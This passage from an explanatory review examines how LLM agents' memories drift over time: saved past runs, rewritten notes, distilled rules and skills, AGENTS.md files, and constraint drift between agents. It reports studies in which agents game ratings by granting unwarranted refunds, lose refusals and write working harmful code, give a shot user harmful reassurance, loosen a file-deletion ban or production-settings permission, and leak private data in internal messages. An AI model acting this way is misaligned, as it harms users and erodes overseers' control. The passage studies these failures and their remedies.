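| Examples of past runs | A fixed policy, such as saving everything, or a reviewer's verdict | Software adds the most similar examples to the context | The agent copies a bad example and saves the copy |
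| Summarized notes | The model that next revises the notes | The agent reads the notes before it starts | A revision distorts a note, and the next revision starts from the distorted version |
| Rules and skills, including code | Often nothing, sometimes a record of how well they worked | The agent follows the rule or runs the code | Runs that followed a bad rule become the evidence for a new one |
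| Instruction files | Whoever edits the file | The agent loads the file at the start of the run | Every later run reads the error as an instruction |

### Past runs as precedents

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, through long series of tasks. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital records (2,392 tasks), one planned the path of a self-driving car (2,000), and one identified attacks in network traffic (1,200). Each agent began with 100 or 180 saved examples, and before each task the software showed it the one to four examples most similar to that task. The researchers varied what the agent added to its memory. In the strictest version, it saved a run only if the result passed a check against the known right answer, a check that stood in for a careful human reviewer.

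| What the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that held up against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they saved every run than when they saved nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the agents imitating saved examples. The more closely a task resembled a saved example's task, the more closely the agent's output resembled the saved output. They found the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

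To see whether errors were building up, they reran the driving tests, replacing the agent's own path in each example with the correct one. The agent immediately did better. When it saved every run, or every run that a language model approved, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened as it did more tasks. Under the strictest policy for saving runs, the gap closed by about the 2,000th task.

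These agents erred far more often than the managers in Liu's model departed from their routine. The hospital-records agent was only 13% accurate, so nearly nine in ten of the runs it saved were wrong, and it is not surprising that they didn't help. The scores also don't show whether an agent settled into one bad practice or failed in many different ways. Only a settled practice would resemble the managers' loss of the reference check.

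Saved runs gave better results in a test on newer models. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on household chores in a text-based world, online shopping and elementary science. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, and after each round the researchers froze the memory and tested them on separate tasks. By the end, agents with no memory succeeded in about 41% of the tests on average, while agents that looked up their own past runs succeeded in 53.5%. These agents, too, saved every run, but they also recorded whether it had succeeded, which may be why the bad runs did less harm.

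### Notes that the model rewrites

Records of whole runs take up a lot of space, so many agents keep notes on what they have learned instead. In a method called Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model can rewrite all its notes after each task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tried this on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

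This is a single case, and the change was sudden rather than gradual. Pentland and colleagues had predicted sudden change in software that adapts to what has happened, but they expected bursts of complexity, and these notes collapsed to almost nothing. Repeated rewriting can also lose notes slowly. If each note has a 99% chance of surviving a rewrite, about 55% of the notes remain after 60 rewrites. The summaries that agents write during a long run lose rules in the same way, but a loss from the notes carries over into later runs.

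Zhang and colleagues avoided rewriting the notes by keeping them as separate items. One copy of the model does the task, another draws lessons from it, and a third turns the lessons into short additions, which ordinary code merges into the list. Each item also carries counts of how often it was helpful or harmful. On AppWorld, averaged over easier and harder tasks and two ways of scoring, the agent without notes scored 42.4, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9, and an agent that learned with separate items as it worked scored 56.1. With a practice phase beforehand, that last agent scored 59.5.

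An agent's notes can be wrong even when they are kept intact. In AppWorld the agent can see whether its code ran, but in some other tasks it gets no feedback. When it labeled items in companies' financial filings without learning the right answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% with itemized notes and to 68.3% with Dynamic Cheatsheet. On financial calculations, also without the answers, itemized notes raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5%, while Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it to 62.5%.

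### Rules and skills

A rule such as "call referees before the interview" is easier to reuse than the full record of a hire, but it leaves out the circumstances that prompted it. In this case, the candidate had another offer, which most candidates don't have.

Such a rule can also come back after someone deletes it. Suppose the hiring agent follows it in 20 hires before a developer notices and removes it. The 20 files remain, so the agent may well write the rule again the next time it draws lessons from its files. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*. It closely resembles how a routine maintains itself in Feldman and Pentland's theory.

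Some evidence suggests that flawed rules lead to more flawed rules. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if test runs that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than runs that did not. In most of six settings, rules drawn from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by 55 percentage points in the most extreme setting. But hard tasks could also produce this result, because runs using either the old rule or the new one would fail more often. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many rules each group contained.

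Their comparison of saving and discarding rules is stronger evidence that saved rules do harm. Agents wrote rules for the current task from their past runs, then either discarded them or kept them for later tasks. Discarding them gave better results in all four tests. On household chores, Llama-4-Scout's success rate was 54.7% when it discarded the rules and 26.7% when it kept them. Qwen3-Coder-Next's rates on the same chores were 96.0% and 92.7%, so saved rules may harm a more capable model's performance much less.

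Saved advice can also affect tasks that it does not mention. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix software bugs for three rounds and distill strategies from its work. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent had no strategies in its context in the first test, so the drop in refusals may come partly from reading pages of any coding advice, rather than from what the agent had learned.

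When the saved skill is a program, an agent can reuse it without looking at how it works. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, eight models each handled 25 pairs of tasks, in which the agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then use it for one that involved a security risk. On average, 65.5% of the cases ended unsafely. In some of these, the tool had an ordinary programming mistake from the start, and reuse carried it into other work. In the rest, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer data and later applied it to medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that can identify a patient.

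### Instruction files and the people who edit them

Many software projects contain a file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that coding agents load by default when they start work. It describes how the project is organized, which tests to run and what to leave alone. In effect it extends the system prompt, but it sits among the project's other files, where people and agents can edit it. The instructions an agent reads can therefore change every week even if the system prompt stays fixed.

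Agents already write some of these files. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) examined 3,602 of them in 3,346 projects and found that about 25% had a visible trace of an agent when they were first added. The true share is probably higher, since not every agent leaves a trace.

People and agents also keep changing the instruction files. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67% of the files for the coding agent Claude Code had changed more than once. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), which summarizes earlier research, reports that such files grow through frequent small additions. Many of these additions may be repairs. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) describes a project in which somebody fixed a test that failed at random and added advice on handling such tests to AGENTS.md in the same commit. In another project, the file changed so that agents would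 no longer run a script that checked coding style.

Each edit like this is deliberate, but many small ones can add up to instructions that nobody planned. Some edits may only update the file to match what the agents already do. Heavy editing was uncommon, though, in the files collected for *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, where only 10, or 6%, had changed ten times or more.

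Editing an agent's instruction file can change how the agent works without changing its success rate, so someone who tracks only success could easily miss this kind of drift. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents with an instruction file ran more tests and used more of the project's own tools, but did not perform meaningfully better. *Agent Skill Evolution* cites a finding that these files add over 20% to the cost of running the model.

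None of these findings shows the whole loop, in which an agent's work leads to an edit that changes the agent's later work. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) proposes studying part of this loop by comparing the code that agents commit in each period between edits.

### Semantic, procedural and goal drift

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, sort the ways in which memory can go wrong over time and propose a system for preventing them, called SSGM. They distinguish three kinds of drift:

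- *Semantic drift* changes what a memory says. A user remarks that he likes mildly spicy food, the agent shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later summary has "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending ghost pepper wings.
- *Procedural drift* changes how the agent works. It finds a roundabout way to do something simple, saves the method, and never looks for a better one.
- *Goal drift* moves the agent's behavior away from its original instructions because of biases that have built up in its memory.

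The ghost pepper wings example is invented, and the paper contains no experiments. Other research gives its categories some support. The agents that copied their own bad driving paths fit procedural drift. The notes that shrank to 122 tokens lost information as in semantic drift, but all at once rather than gradually. For goal drift, Lam and colleagues cite Rath's paper, whose figures come from simulated workflows.

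They measure how far the current memory has moved from a true record by converting both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two from 1. Their theorem assumes that each summary adds at most a small error, ε, so the total after T summaries is at most Tε. If the system restores the memory from the original record every N summaries, the error can never exceed about Nε, plus whatever the restoration misses.

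The theorem gives only upper bounds, so it doesn't show that memory without restoration drifts in proportion to time. Errors could partly cancel out, and a measure based on cosine similarity cannot rise above 2. Most of the protection also depends on the assumption that restoration works. Lam and colleagues hypothesize that their checks keep drift within limits over more than 100 turns, but they leave this for others to test. Testing it may require a finer measure, because two long memories can score as nearly identical in overall meaning even when one is missing a "not".

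### How selection gives drift a direction

Chance plays a large part in which practices spread when an agent saves every run. An agent that saves only high-scoring runs also keeps whatever raised their scores.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B and gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed about equally safe until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. In the logs for rounds 50 to 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. After that, it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This happened without any instruction to be generous or any attack by a customer. Ten questions in one simulated setting are a small sample, but this is among the clearest cases of an agent changing its practice because of its own earlier run.

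Selection can have the same effect without such a turning point. Suppose an agent gives refunds in 10% of its runs, and customers rate 90% of the runs with a refund highly, but only 60% of the others. If the agent saves only the highly rated runs, about 14% of the saved runs include a refund. If it then copies those runs at random and filters the results again, the odds of a refund rise by half each time. By the sixth round of filtering, most of the saved runs include a refund, and by the tenth about 87% do, but someone reviewing the memory would see only highly rated runs.

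Selecting agents by score can also weaken behavior that the score doesn't measure. Shao and colleagues let a program rearrange the steps of a coding agent for 20 rounds, keeping the arrangements that did best on programming problems. The agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests before this and 5.6% afterwards. The winning arrangement, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers and then choose one. The choosing step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which can be more harmful when the request is harmful. Refusals earned no points on the programming problems, so the selection did nothing to preserve them.

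The building directors in Feldman's study, by contrast, replaced a method of assessing damage that did well by the usual measure, the money it brought in. A filter that kept the runs that brought in the most money would have preserved the old method.

Agents can also follow a misleading record they did not produce. Shao and colleagues wrote histories for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, and in each history a shortcut had earned high ratings. One showed a medical agent doing well by reassuring people, and an agent given it then told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases with the history and in none without it. GPT-5 chose it least often. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result shows how strongly a record can influence an agent, but not how often agents would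 produce such a record on their own.

Selection can improve agents as readily as it can make them worse. Xiong and colleagues' agents improved the most when they kept only runs that matched the correct answer, because the score then measured exactly what the agents were meant to achieve.

### One agent's output as another's precedent

When several agents share a task, the next agent may have only the previous agent's summary to work from. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *constraint drift* for cases where a safety rule stops controlling what the agents do, even though it is still somewhere in the records. In one example, a ban on deleting files outside a certain folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files" in the next agent's instructions. In another, permission to inspect the production settings becomes permission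 to edit them.

Latour described a similar change in directors' orders, but in a team of agents it can be harder to notice because the final answer may look fine. Li and colleagues replayed cases from AgentLeak, a test of privacy leaks among cooperating agents, and found that checking only the final answers could make a system look safe while its internal messages still exposed private information. This finding helps locate violations more than it explains how a rule weakens from one agent to the next, for which they give only illustrative examples.

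Agents can also set precedents for each other deliberately. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites Feldman and Pentland, describes teams of coding agents that make their own working rules. When the same kind of problem recurs, an agent can propose a rule. If the rule passes a check and the team approves it, the software starts to enforce it, and the team can later amend or retire it. In one run, after repeated problems with changes to shared interfaces, an agent proposed at step 12 that such changes require a review and up-to-date test results. The team adopted the rule at step 21 and amended it at steps 33 and 59. By step 336, the software had enforced it 211 times.

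In a study of 360 runs on ten software projects with GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Du and colleagues compared these teams with similar teams that could not make rules. The finished software fully met 19.8% of requirements when teams could make rules and 14.1% when they could not. The rules also helped agents that had not written them, much as the summer camp's habits survived its staff turnover. New agents on a new project passed 34.6% of the tests when they could read an earlier team's rules and 25.4% without inherited rules.

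Each of these rules is a deliberate change, closer to the building directors' inventory than to drift. But the set as a whole could still drift if rules pile up. In 60 of the runs, teams adopted 405 rules and had dropped only 12 by the end. Runs of 336 steps are too short to show what happens to a rule once the reason for it is gone.

### Remedies and their costs

Lam and colleagues' proposal centers on *keeping an original that the agent cannot change*. The agent may revise its working memory, but a protected log keeps the raw observations, and the system can block any new memory that contradicts a set of core facts. An original like this can limit drift, as a fixed prompt does within a run, if the system refers back to it. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that checking every new memory takes time and that a strict check could reject accurate new information, such as a user's change of address.

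The design that Wang and colleagues recommend comes closest to testing this idea. The agent keeps the raw records of its runs, writes fresh guidance for each task, and then discards that guidance. This design averaged 59.9% across nine combinations of models and tasks, against 49.0% for agents that kept only their rules and 49.3% for agents that kept both rules and runs. It also made the fewest model calls on average. But the agent's earlier guidance shaped what it did in those runs, so the records are not a neutral starting point.

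A simpler measure is to tell the agent to use its memories only as reference and decide for itself. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this raised the coding agent's refusal rate for harmful requests from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. It also reduced harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Good evidence supports *reviewing runs before saving them*, but the benefit depends on the reviewer. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, saving only the runs that a language model approved more than doubled the hospital-records agent's accuracy compared with saving every run. With the same reviewer, however, the driving agent did worse than if it had saved nothing new. Checking runs against the right answers helped all three agents, but an agent would be unnecessary if those answers were available for every task. A human reviewer would have needed to check 2,392 answers about hospital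 records.

*Deleting what works badly* has the same weakness. Xiong and colleagues removed examples if the runs that used them had scored poorly on average. With the strict reviewer, this raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the language model as the reviewer, it lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model misjudged some runs and deleted good examples. Deleting rarely used examples is safer for average performance. It cut the hospital-records agent's memory from 1,012 examples to 302 with no loss of accuracy. But the agent could lose an example that it needs only in emergencies, and average accuracy would barely reflect the loss.

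Deleting a bad rule also leaves its effects in the saved runs. Wang and colleagues tested a method that dropped the worst fifth of its well-tried rules every second round. It did better than a plain store of rules in one of six settings and worse in four, although it also wrote and retrieved rules differently.

*Turning rules into executable checks* makes compliance partly independent of the agent. When Du and colleagues gave new agents the earlier team's rules as working checks instead of text alone, the agents passed 41.2% of tests, up from 34.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so the true gain could be very small. In separate runs where teams made their own rules, teams with checks fully met 22.2% of the requirements, compared with 15.0% for teams with text alone. The checks added little overhead for the new agents, but the complete system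 of proposing, approving and enforcing rules used about 7.3 million tokens per run, compared with 4.3 million for teams without it.

Li and colleagues go further by proposing a signed record of every safety rule, which software consults before any critical action. They show that no critical action could then break a rule, as long as every such action passes through the software and each rule has a correct test. A ban on deleting files outside a folder is easy to test, but an instruction like "Check references where appropriate" is harder, and an agent that has to interpret it can still drift. The software also enforces bad rules as reliably as good ones, so a team may find it harder to drift away from a mistaken rule once it has been turned into an automatic check.
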